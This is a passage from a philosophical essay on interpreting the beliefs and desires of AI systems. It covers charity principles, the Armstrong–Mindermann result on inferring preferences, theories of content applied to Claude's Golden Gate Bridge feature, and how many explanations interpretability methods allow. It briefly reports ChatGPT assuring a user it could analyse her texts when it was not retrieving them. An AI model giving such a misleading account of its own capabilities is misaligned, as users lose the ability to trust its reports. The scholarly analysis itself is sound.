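for any positive numbers $k_s$ that leave the new probabilities adding up to 1. In the table, $k_s$ is 0.5 for rain and 1.5 for dry weather. Every action keeps its expected utility, so Karl makes the same choices on both readings. Decision theorists can recover a single set of probabilities from choices if they assume that a prize is worth the same to Karl in every state of the world. This is often sensible when the prize is money, but it is an assumption about his desires, and his choices can't confirm it.

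### Three kinds of charity and a lost queen

Interpreters need charity to fill this gap, and philosophers have disagreed about what it should maximise. Consider a chess program that takes a pawn with its queen and at once loses the queen to another pawn. At least three readings fit the move:

- *Blunder.* The program wants to win and falsely believes that its queen is safe.
- *Giveaway.* The program wants to lose its pieces, which is the aim in some variants of chess, and correctly believes that it will lose the queen.
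- *Blind spot.* The program wants to win and has no belief at all about the opponent's reply.

In his early statements of charity, Davidson told interpreters to make speakers right as often as possible. If we count true beliefs about this one move, the giveaway reading does best, because it attributes a correct belief instead of an error, though it also attributes an odd desire. The rest of the game may reverse the result. If the program carefully defends its rooks, an interpreter who says it wants to lose them must also say it has false beliefs about what those defensive moves will do. Davidson also wanted the interpreter to find the speaker "a lover of the good", a phrase Lewis quotes, but this doesn't help much in deciding what would be good for a chess program. He later put more weight on making speakers intelligible, even if that meant attributing some mistakes to them.

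Richard Grandy had already proposed something similar in "Reference, Meaning and Belief" (1973). Under his *principle of humanity*, we should prefer interpretations on which a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings are connected in the way ours are. He imagined Paul, who arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man Paul can see is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man who really has a martini is out of sight in the garden, and he is a philosopher. If we maximised truth, we would interpret Paul as expressing a true belief about the man in the garden, but it is much more natural to think he made an understandable mistake about the man he can see.

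The principle of humanity favours reading the chess move as a blunder, since beginners often grab a pawn and overlook the recapture. This could be misleading if the program took the pawn because it scores each position immediately after its own move and never examines the opponent's replies. Humans rarely make the move for that reason. A beginner might notice the danger on a second look, but the program would take the pawn every time it faced the position.

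In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson proposed that interpreters should maximise the knowledge they attribute to people, so beliefs that are true by luck don't count in an interpretation's favour. His example is a man who thinks he can read people's life stories in their faces. The man looks at a stranger and forms many beliefs, all false of her but, by coincidence, all true of another woman he has never met. Maximising truth would imply that his beliefs are about the other woman. Maximising knowledge avoids this result because he is in no position to know anything about her.

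If the chess program never examines replies, it isn't in a position to know that it will lose the queen. The true belief in the giveaway reading would then be a lucky guess, and there is no reason to attribute the false belief in the blunder reading either, which leaves the blind spot reading. If the program does examine replies and takes the pawn anyway, it may well know that it will lose the queen, and the case for the giveaway reading is stronger. Williamson's standard therefore depends on both how the program works and which moves it makes. This is an advantage with machines, but someone still has to decide which connections between the program and the board amount to knowledge.

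### Why simplicity cannot replace charity

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a scientist can't avoid these assumptions by choosing the simplest account that fits the agent's behaviour. They describe an agent by its *policy* $\pi$, which is what it does in every situation. They explain the policy with a *reward function* $R$ and a *planner* $p$. The reward function gives the value the agent places on each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the agent's rationality and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the agent if $p(R) = \pi$.

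Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since we can choose a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. So even an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation can't infer anything about what it wants without assuming something about how it plans.

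We would normally reject a planner like that as absurd and look for something simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. Applied to the chess program, three of the simplest pairs are these:

| What the program wants | How it chooses its moves |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since every move has reward 0 | It plays the moves it plays, whatever the rewards |
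| To play exactly the moves it plays, which have reward 1 while all others have 0 | It picks the move with the highest reward |
| To avoid exactly the moves it plays, which have reward −1 while all others have 0 | It picks the move with the lowest reward |

These pairs are simple because they contain little beyond the policy. A short program can recover the policy from any fitting pair by running the planner on the reward function, and another short program can construct each pair in the table from the policy. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than those in the table.

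Even if we ruled out the three pairs by hand, for any pair that fits, the pair that reverses both the reward function and the planner would also fit and be about equally simple. A program that is rewarded for winning and is good at getting reward makes the same moves as one that is rewarded for losing and is terrible at getting reward. A machine trying to serve human preferences would work against them if it settled on the reversed pair.

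The results depend on the computer language used to measure length, because someone could design a language in which the right answer had a very short description. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. They also conjecture that any pair we would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, pointing out that people's biases are intricate. For example, anchoring on irrelevant numbers seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The reversal result doesn't need the conjecture and is enough to show that simplicity can't identify an agent's preferences.

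People nevertheless often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they could not have deduced from observation. Lewis's principle of charity would exclude a Karl who wants only to make exactly the movements he makes, so the theorem isn't a counterexample to Lewis's credo. It does show how much interpretation depends on charity when behaviour is the only evidence.

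### Does charity only measure likeness to us?

If interpreters supply these assumptions from their own case, an attribution of belief may mainly reflect how much a creature resembles the interpreter. Stephen Stich argued for something close to this in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). On his account, to say that someone believes it is raining is to say that they are in a state similar to the one that would normally lead us to say sincerely that it is raining.

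One of Stich's examples is Mrs T, an elderly woman with severe memory loss. When asked what happened to President McKinley, she replies that he was assassinated, but she can't say whether he is dead or what an assassination is. Most people hesitate to say that she believes McKinley was assassinated, and Stich thought this was because her state has become so unlike ours. If he is right, a mind very different from a human one might work perfectly well yet have no beliefs that we could report. A label such as "deception" would then indicate only a resemblance to what goes on in people when they deceive.

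Davidson and Lewis could have replied that some rationality is part of what belief and desire are. For Lewis, a set of states counts as someone's beliefs and desires only if it more or less conforms to the principles of common sense. A state that never responded to evidence, never combined with other states and never affected action would not be a belief in a human or in anything else. This reply explains the case of Mrs T at least as well as Stich's account does. Her state no longer leads her to conclude that McKinley is dead, so it has lost much of what made it a belief about an assassination, whether or not it resembles any state of ours.

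The reply requires few assumptions about human psychology if the question is whether a system has beliefs at all. The system must respond to evidence and act in ways that its beliefs and desires would justify, but it need not share our tastes or make our mistakes. Saying *which* beliefs it has requires many more assumptions. Someone who has seen only green emeralds might expect emeralds to stay green, or to be green until 2030 and blue afterwards. Both expectations are coherent and fit the evidence, but only the first is natural for us. Lewis's improved principle of charity excludes the second by assuming that Karl learns from evidence roughly as we do, and it fixes Karl's desires by assuming that he has roughly our basic values. These are assumptions about human psychology, so Stich's charge is fair against attributions that depend on them.

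For some machines we could replace these assumptions with others. A chess program's designers wrote or trained it to win. This is evidence against the giveaway reading, and it doesn't depend on what human players want. Lewis (1983) took a similar approach in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, where he decided that we should interpret Karl by whichever scheme works best for his kind. If a state normally means that a pocket calculator is storing a certain number, it means this even in a defective calculator where the state has different effects. But Lewis admitted that it may be unclear which kind is relevant, and that attitudes may then be indeterminate. A language model could be grouped with other copies of itself, with all language models, or with the users of English, and these groups might call for different interpretations.

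### Interpreting language models

*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, propose that a good explanation makes accurate predictions that cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to work out. An apple's "desire" to fall explains little, because we can't say independently when the apple has this desire. But if we tell a language model that Lu is a professor of French history, the hypothesis that the model believes this lets us predict that it will say Lu does research, teaches and reads French. In principle, we could predict the same answers from the model's billions of weights, but a person could not feasibly do the calculation.

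Lederman and Mahowald's more surprising evidence comes from a game in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though presumably nobody had used it for him before. Ordinary theories of naming explain this reference if the model intended it, but it is harder to explain if models only pass on the meanings of human texts, as a photocopier does. Lederman and Mahowald treat this as some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, though not that they are conscious.

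Stich could object that attributing beliefs makes prediction easy for us because we have practised it on each other all our lives. Lederman and Mahowald can partly answer this, because they hold that people can be wrong about which explanation is good. After talking with ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, for an hour, someone might be convinced that it had beliefs. They would be wrong, because the hypothesis that ELIZA looks up stock replies predicts its failures better. But this answer works only when the rival hypotheses make different predictions, and the two readings of the woman who calls emeralds "blue" make the same ones.

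Interpretationism also doesn't require a belief to have its own neuron or direction, so failing to find one would not show that the model lacks the belief. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask for evidence about both a model's internal representations and its behaviour. They find strong evidence that language models have internal representations of the world, but they consider it an open question whether the models act stably enough for us to explain their outputs as the pursuit of goals. They add that there may be no determinate fact about how our concepts of the mind apply to such systems. They contrast their approach with a more direct argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who hold that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions.

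Someone who is convinced that a model has goals must still work out which goals it has. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, observes that if a person gave the same replies as a model, we would assume they wanted to be cooperative and believed their words would achieve this. A desire to produce text that people rate highly might lead to the same replies, so this is another case in which behaviour might not determine which belief and desire the model has.

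Chalmers suggests a way to discuss such questions without first deciding whether a model has a mind. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he says that a system has a *quasi-belief* that Paris is in France if an appropriate scheme of interpretation would interpret its behaviour as showing that belief. This stipulation leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. He thinks current models are consistent enough to have many quasi-beliefs. The term usefully avoids a distraction, but the whole dispute between Davidson, Grandy and Williamson then becomes a dispute about which scheme is appropriate.

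Chatbots seem to offer an interpreter a shortcut because they produce sentences in a language we already know. If those sentences have their ordinary English meanings, we could start with the meanings and work out the beliefs from them. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have these. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the ordinary meanings and uses them to criticise the chatbot. In one example, ChatGPT assured a user named Guinzburg that it could analyse her texts when it was not retrieving them. The assurance was misleading because its words had their ordinary meaning. Even with that meaning settled, we can't use Davidson's method to find the chatbot's beliefs, because the method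 starts with sentences the speaker holds true, and we are still trying to find out whether ChatGPT held this one true.

### Removing the human features

Cappelen and Dever take a different approach in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They start from *externalism*, the view that the content of words and thoughts depends partly on their causes and surroundings, and argue that existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on people. For example, Saul Kripke held that a name passes from one speaker to another when the new speaker intends to use it as the previous one did, but a machine may have no such intentions. Cappelen and Dever would treat the intention as the human version of a more general connection, and ask whether the machine has another version of it. They aim to explain how a lending program's output could be about an applicant's risk of default even if the program has nothing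 like human psychology.

This requires a way to tell which features of a theory are merely human. Cappelen and Dever propose choosing the theory of meaning that maximises the *interpreter's* knowledge, whereas Williamson wanted to maximise the speaker's. A person who reads "high risk" on the lending program's screen may learn something about the applicant, and on Cappelen and Dever's proposal that knowledge helps determine what the output means.

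Lederman and Mahowald object that the standard is too generous. They imagine a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and whose croak sounds like "rain" to English speakers. Someone who took the croak for the English word would gain knowledge about the weather, but the frog has not said anything in English. Cappelen and Dever could add a condition to exclude the frog, but it would have to do so without also excluding the lending program.

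The proposal also has difficulty with states inside a model that nobody was meant to read. It doesn't require the machine to have much human psychology, but it makes the meaning of the machine's states depend partly on human readers. If no person could learn anything from a distinction the model used, it is hard to see how the proposal could give that distinction any content, however much the model's behaviour depended on it.

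## Does access to a system's internals fix its meanings?

Quine's linguist and Davidson's interpreter could observe only what a speaker said and did. Lewis assumed access to every physical fact about Karl, though nobody can record the state of a whole human brain. Researchers at an AI company are much closer to the position Lewis imagined, because they can read every weight and activation in a model, rerun the model on any input, and change one number at a time to observe the effect.

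Chalmers proposes a version of Lewis's problem for this situation, which he calls *computational interpretation*. We start with a system's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, add any relevant facts about its surroundings, and work out its propositional attitudes. He wants the result to take the form of a *thought log*, a running list of what the system judges and what it aims at. His sample log is for a chess program:

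| Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | To win this game |
| Judgment, with a credence of 0.8 | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | To move the queen to f8 |
| Action | Moves the queen to f8 |

With a log like this, we could tell whether a program that loses its queen has blundered or wants to lose its pieces, since the first entry would differ in the two cases. The log could never be complete, because a system that believes Paris is in France arguably also believes that either Paris is in France or pigs can fly, and so on without end. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the moment, or the most significant ones.

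Nobody can yet build a general thought log, and the obstacle is partly philosophical. Activations are numbers and the entries in the log are propositions, so we need a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Philosophers have several, and each directs researchers to a different measurement:

| Theory | What fixes a state's content | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Information | What the state reliably responds to | Which inputs activate it |
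| Use | What the state leads the system to do | What changes when someone alters it |
| Selection | The job for which evolution or training preserved it | How it reduced errors during training |
| Inferential role | Its connections to other states | Which states activate it, and which it activates |

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature is a useful test case because the researchers examined both what activates it and how it affects the model's output.

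The strength of the feature for an activation $x$ is

$$f(x) = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

where $w$ is a list of learned weights and $b$ is a learned constant. The result is zero for most inputs, but it can be any positive number, so the feature can be weakly or strongly active. To check their label, the researchers took about 1,000 cases in which the feature was active and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each text fitted the label. The texts that activated the feature most strongly fitted very well, and almost all of them referred to the bridge. Weaker activations also came from similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions.

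*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that most activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are weak. By Anthropic's ratings, the median text that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The critic compares naming the feature after the bridge to calling water "the drowning liquid", which describes water only in extreme cases. *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's announcement for the general public, nevertheless describes the feature as the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge.

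### Information and the possibility of error

On the simplest informational theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The feature's content would then be something like "the Golden Gate Bridge, or a similar bridge, or another monument", and the feature could never be wrong, because anything that activated it would be part of its content. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with someone who sees a fox in poor light and takes it for a dog. If the fox helps determine what the thought is about, the thought means "dog or fox", and the person has made no mistake.

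We might count only causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light and a short distance. This excludes a fox mistaken for a dog in poor light, but not another bridge that Claude's input names clearly. We could instead count only strong activations, which would give the content "Golden Gate Bridge". But if we choose the cut-off because only texts about that bridge produce activations above it, we have assumed the label we meant to test.

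Jerry Fodor proposed a different repair. Foxes make people think "dog" only because dogs do, but dogs would have this effect even if foxes didn't, so on his view the thought means dog. To apply his idea to Claude, we would have to know whether the feature responds to other bridges only because it responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers could try retraining the model to break one connection at a time, but the retraining might also change the feature's content.

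Even if we could exclude the other bridges, we would still have to decide which link in the causal chain the feature represents. A dog affects the light, the light affects the retina, and the retina affects the brain, so why does the resulting thought represent the dog and not the pattern on the retina? Similarly, the Golden Gate Bridge affects Claude only through pictures and writing about it. Templeton and colleagues found that the feature responds to pictures even though they had trained the autoencoder only on text, which is evidence that the feature doesn't represent particular words. But it could still represent mentions and depictions of the bridge rather than the bridge itself.

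### Use

When the researchers amplified the feature, Claude talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge and identified itself as the bridge. A feature for bridges in general should have made it talk about other bridges too. Judged by its use, then, the feature seems to have a narrower content than the simple informational theory assigns it. Chalmers observes that philosophers increasingly combine information and use, but a combined theory needs a rule for cases like this one, where the two give different contents.

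The amplification is also less informative than it seems, because the researchers set the feature to ten times its highest recorded value. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, calls such steering somewhat artificial and notes that it often breaks the model. The weak activations that occur in ordinary text might have quite different effects. Claude's claim to be the bridge is another reason for caution, because thinking intensely about an object doesn't usually lead people to believe they are that object. The amplified feature may have overwhelmed whatever Claude normally uses to represent itself.

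A theory based on use also doesn't easily distinguish a thought about the bridge from an instruction to talk about it. Amplifying either would make Claude more likely to mention the bridge, so we can't tell from the experiment which one the researchers amplified.

### Selection and training history

*Teleological* theories explain error by appealing to functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of doing so, because natural selection favoured pineal glands for secreting it. Similarly, if a state has the function of indicating cats, it misrepresents when a small fox activates it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the training of language models is enough like natural selection to give their internal states such functions.

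On this view, the feature's content depends on whether its response to other bridges improved Claude's predictions during training. If it didn't, those responses are misfires and the content may be the Golden Gate Bridge alone. If it helped Claude predict words such as "span" and "toll", the content is probably broader. In the discussion under the LessWrong critique, one researcher remarks informally that removing the weak activations of such features generally harms a model's predictions, though less than removing the strong ones. If that is true of this feature, we can't easily dismiss its weak responses as misfires.

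Selection can also fail to distinguish things that occurred together. A frog snaps at flies because of an internal state that might represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving object. In its ancestors' environment, small dark moving objects were usually flies, which were food, so the state would have been equally useful whichever it represented. Similarly, an internal state of Claude's might represent the Golden Gate Bridge, mentions of the bridge, or passages in which "Golden Gate" is a likely next phrase, because these coincided in its training data. The training rewarded accurate prediction of text, so a teleological theory might favour the last of these, which is about words.

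If content depends on history, examining a system's present state won't be enough to determine what its representations mean. Philosophers discuss this using Swampman, a being that forms by chance and is physically identical to an ordinary person. Classical teleological theories imply that Swampman's states represent nothing, because they have no history of selection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports that the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that these states would represent nothing at first, but thinks they would acquire content as Swampman learned from his successes and failures. A network whose weights matched Claude's by chance would be a similar case. Inspecting the weights could not distinguish it from Claude, and if its weights stayed fixed, it might never learn in the way Shea requires.

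### Inferential role

The feature's connections to other features can also help narrow its content. Grindrod describes how researchers traced a model's completion of "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is". Features for capitals and states activate one for Texas, which makes "Austin" more likely. Suppose researchers traced the bridge feature in the same way and found that it activated features for San Francisco and for 1937, the year the bridge opened. This would favour "Golden Gate Bridge" over "monument" even if other monuments sometimes activated the feature.

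But the features for San Francisco and 1937 need labels too, and their labels are open to the same doubts. Quine's proxy functions show that we can change what every item in a system refers to while preserving all the connections between the items. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that different models can arrange their representations in similar patterns without being sensitive to the same property of the input.

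If every connection contributes to content, learning one new fact about San Francisco might change what the feature represents. For words, Grindrod and his colleagues reply that two models capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both, so a small change in the connections makes only a small difference. This works well for a word like "bridge" that both models contain. It is harder to apply to features because they don't have shared names, so researchers would have to match them across the two models before comparing their neighbours.

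### Facts outside the system

According to externalism, content may also depend on surroundings that no scan of the system reveals. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that another substance, XYZ, takes the place of water. People there use the word "water" to refer to XYZ. Twin Earth could also have its own Golden Gate Bridge and a model trained on texts identical to Claude's, with identical weights and activations. Each model would presumably represent the bridge on its own planet.

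Anyone who knows where the texts came from knows which bridge they are about, so this is not a case of indeterminacy. Chalmers can handle this case by including facts about the environment in the evidence. When those facts are unavailable, he recommends *narrow content*, which depends only on a system's internal state. Someone on either planet may think of water as "the clear liquid around here", and both models may represent something like "the long red bridge in the city that these texts call San Francisco". Narrow content is often enough to predict behaviour, since the two models would give the same answers. But "long", "red" and "bridge" also need contents, and we would have to work these out from the models' internal connections, which is difficult.

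### Can a network mean addition?

Arithmetic seems to avoid these problems, since addition has no surroundings to investigate and no blurry photographs. Saul Kripke argued in 1982, in a book on Wittgenstein, that even here it is hard to say what makes one interpretation correct. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that this person has always used "plus" to mean *quus*:

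$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the person meant quus, an operation that matches addition on all their earlier sums, their answer to this new sum should have been 5. The sceptic asks what makes it true that they meant addition instead. Unlike Quine, the sceptic lets us use any fact about the person's mind as well as their behaviour. Suppose we find a rule in their mind, such as "count the two piles together". The sceptic will ask why "count" means counting and not some operation that differs for large piles. We could appeal to the answers the person would give to new sums, but some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers.

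Some real networks behave as though they were following a rule like quus. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested networks on addition. The networks were almost perfect on numbers of the lengths they had seen in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. Six remedies from earlier research often raised the length at which accuracy collapsed, but none prevented the collapse. Barman and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks hadn't learned addition, since the accuracy of a system that had learned it should decline gradually.

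A network that fails to add long numbers may still have learned addition. It could apply the correct carrying procedure in every column but fail to keep track of the columns when a number has more of them than it saw in training. If researchers examined the network's internals, found a single procedure for adding digits and carrying, and traced the failure to whatever keeps track of the columns, they would have good reason to conclude that the network adds but breaks down on long numbers. They would not have that reason if they found only a large store of memorised sums.

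Kripke anticipated this appeal to machinery. He objected that every real machine is finite and can break down, and that we have to know what a machine is supposed to compute before we can call any of its outputs a breakdown. If the network's outputs differ from the correct sums on long numbers, we could say that it is adding and the component that tracks the columns has failed, or that it is computing a function other than addition and the component is working perfectly. Both descriptions fit every weight and activation, but the first is simpler.

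### Who decides what is natural?

Lewis thought that this kind of simplicity helps determine what words refer to. On this proposal, which Chalmers sets out in *Twentieth Excursus*, the most natural properties are the fundamental ones of physics, and other properties are more natural the more easily we can define them in terms of those. When several candidates fit a word equally well, the word refers to the most natural one, so "plus" means addition and "green" doesn't mean "green until 2030 and blue afterwards".

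On this account, physics determines which meanings are natural, whether the system is a person or a machine. That would appeal to anyone who worries that charity brings in human assumptions, but it doesn't help much with Claude. Definitions of "bridge" and "monument" in terms of particles would both be very long, and it is far from obvious which would be longer. Naturalness can rule out contrived candidates such as "bridge until 2030 and rabbit afterwards", but researchers weren't seriously considering those.

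Chalmers also doubts that naturalness helps fix meaning independently of speakers' judgments. "Gold" refers to the element rather than a mixed category of gold and fool's gold, but speakers who know the chemistry would choose the element anyway. When naturalness and speakers' considered judgments conflict, the speakers seem to be right. A rectangle is simpler than the outline of Europe, but this doesn't show that everyone is wrong about where Europe's borders are. So perhaps naturalness matters only because people usually intend to talk about natural categories.

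If that is right, the appeal to naturalness is harder to extend to features. We can't ask a direction in activation space whether fool's gold is gold, as we could ask a speaker. Claude could tell us how it uses the word "bridge", but the feature might not match that use. In practice, researchers choose the candidate meaning that seems natural to them. They could instead treat a category as natural for a network if the network learns it easily, which would depend less on human habits. But how easily a category is learned varies between kinds of network, just as the length of Armstrong and Mindermann's programs depends on the programming language.

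### Content as an explanatory gloss

These difficulties lead some philosophers to expect less from theories of content. In a comment on the philosophy blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan writes that no existing informational or teleological theory picks out content as precise as we assume mental representations to have. In her own work, she treats everyday content as an explanatory *gloss*. The scientific theory of a mechanism specifies the mathematical function it computes. Theorists then add talk of flies or bridges to explain how computing that function helps the system with some task, and those interested in different tasks may add different glosses. One researcher might call Claude's feature "Golden Gate Bridge" to explain its answers about San Francisco, and another "landmark" to explain why it responds to the Eiffel Tower.

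This describes how researchers often use labels, but it makes content depend on their interests, which have content too. Something must make a researcher's interest an interest in bridges. If it is a further gloss, another theorist has to supply it, and that theorist's interests need a gloss in turn. If it is something about the researcher's brain and history, we need a theory of content after all, and that theory might apply directly to Claude. Neander (2015) argues more generally in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist* that such views, when pressed, tend to become one of their rivals, on which content is non-physical, doesn't exist, or has a naturalistic explanation.

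If Egan is right, a label would also establish less in a dispute. One laboratory might label a state "deception" and another might label the same state "role-play" because they were explaining different things, and neither would be wrong about the model.

### What remains of Quine's argument

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference paper, applies Quine's worry to thought logging. If interpretationism is true and several incompatible interpretations satisfy all the constraints equally well, a thought log has no unique sequence of beliefs and desires to recover, and its entries depend on the interpreter's earlier choices. The paper concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

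Its abstract gives no example of two equally good logs, and such examples are harder to find when we can look inside the system. Karl's choices between tickets didn't reveal whether he thought rain was likely or just valued the prize more when it rained. In a machine that made the same choices, researchers might find an internal state whose value matched the frequency of rain, rose when the forecast was bad and stayed the same when the prize changed. This would be good evidence about the probability the machine assigned to rain, and so about how much it valued the prize.

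Internal evidence could also help with Quine's foreign physicist, whose theory we could translate as either of two rival theories. If she were a machine, we could change whether she accepted one theoretical sentence and see which others she then accepted or rejected. This could reveal links among her sentences that her answers alone might not, and a good translation has to preserve such links.

The inscrutability of reference is harder to remove. No experiment on what activates a state can show whether it represents rabbits or rabbit stages. Researchers might find other states for counting and sameness, but they would have to interpret those too, just as Quine's linguist did. Causal ties could rule out the more far-fetched proxy functions, but researchers would need a reason to accept a causal theory of content, and examining the system's internals can't provide one.

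Whether a model represents rabbits or rabbit stages rarely matters in practice, but the disjunction problem matters more. Suppose a "deception" feature also responds to actors in a play. Further experiments can show how strongly it responds to them and how that response affects the model's behavior. Researchers also need a theory of content to decide whether the feature misrepresents the actors as deceivers or represents a broader category that includes them.

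## Do interpretability methods return a single explanation?

Consider an electronic gate with two inputs and one output, each at a high or a low voltage. The output is high only when both inputs are high. If high means 1 and low means 0, the gate computes AND, because its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0 and low means 1, the same gate computes OR, because its output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1:

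| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Measuring the voltages more carefully won't show which function the gate computes. Connecting it to other gates won't either, since we can swap the labels on all of them together, much as Quine's proxy functions reinterpret every name and predicate at once. John Searle concluded that physics alone never makes something a computer, because someone has to assign symbols to its physical states. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that almost any object, even a rock, passes through the states of any simple program if we can assign the labels freely enough. Critics replied that an object runs a program only if it would also have responded correctly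 in situations that never arose. Interpretability researchers apply a similar test when they change a network's internal states and check what happens.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether more than one explanation can pass such tests. A method has *identifiability*, a term they borrowed from statistics, if exactly one explanation meets its standards. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Explaining how the network does this means specifying which simpler logic gates it combines and which neurons act as those gates.

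Some researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour (the *where*) and then interpret its parts (the *what*). Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit in the XOR network, with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for consistent ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A reading was consistent if translating a neuron's inputs into 0s and 1s and applying the gate gave the same answer as running the neuron and translating its output. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average, or about 45,500 in total.

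This count excludes readings that merely swap 0 and 1, as in the AND/OR example, because the researchers fixed in advance which activations would count as 1. They also list 24 readings of one circuit in another XOR network. Some of these differ because they use different cut-offs between 0 and 1. For example, one neuron in the circuit has its lowest activation when the inputs differ, a higher one when both are 0, and its highest when both are 1. With a cut-off of 0.151, the neuron signals that the inputs match, but with a cut-off of 0.397, it signals that both are 1. Other readings differ only for combinations of activations that never occur, much as addition and quus differ only for sums that nobody has done.

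The total therefore exaggerates the disagreement somewhat. The neuron exceeds 0.151 when the inputs match, and it also exceeds 0.397 when both inputs are 1. These two readings conflict only if we also claim that the network uses one of these distinctions and not the other. We could investigate that by setting the neuron to its middle level while holding the other neurons fixed.

Other researchers look for the *what* before the *where*. They propose an algorithm and search the network for neurons that carry it out. One algorithm for XOR computes "A or B" and "A and B", then outputs 1 if "A or B" is 1 and "A and B" is 0. To test whether certain neurons represent "A and B", researchers use an *interchange intervention*:

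1. They run the network on the inputs 1 and 0, for which "A and B" is 0, and record the activations of those neurons.
2. They run it again on the inputs 1 and 1, but replace the activations of those neurons with the recorded ones.
3. They check whether the output is 1. The algorithm predicts this because "A or B" is still 1 while "A and B" has become 0, although the correct XOR of 1 and 1 is 0.

Méloux and colleagues tested just two algorithms on the XOR network in this way. They found that 159 matches between an algorithm and the network's neurons passed every test, including matches for both algorithms. This count excludes any match contained in a larger one.

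Larger networks had many more explanations. As the researchers widened the two middle layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm. The numbers fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, although the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. A language model is vastly larger than these networks but also has far more to learn, so we can't predict from these experiments how many explanations it would have.

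Quine's linguist could hope that another question would help, but Méloux and colleagues had every weight and could try all four inputs, so more data of the same kind would not have reduced the number of explanations. The standards for an explanation may have been too weak to pick out the right one, so the result doesn't show that there is no fact about how the network computes XOR.

### Any algorithm in any network

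The interchange test is part of *causal abstraction*, a theory meant to define precisely when a network carries out an algorithm. The theory requires a map from the network's states to the algorithm's states under which interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

Because a network may spread one variable over many neurons, researchers usually transform its activations before swapping anything. Let $h_b$ be the activation on the input they are testing and $h_s$ the activation on the input from which they borrow a value. They apply a reversible transformation $\phi$, called an *alignment map*, to both. They then copy the numbers that stand for the variable $v$ from one result to the other, and reverse the transformation:

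$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_b) \text{ with the numbers for } v \text{ taken from } \phi(h_s)\big)$$

The network continues from $h'$, and the researchers record how often its output agrees with the algorithm's.

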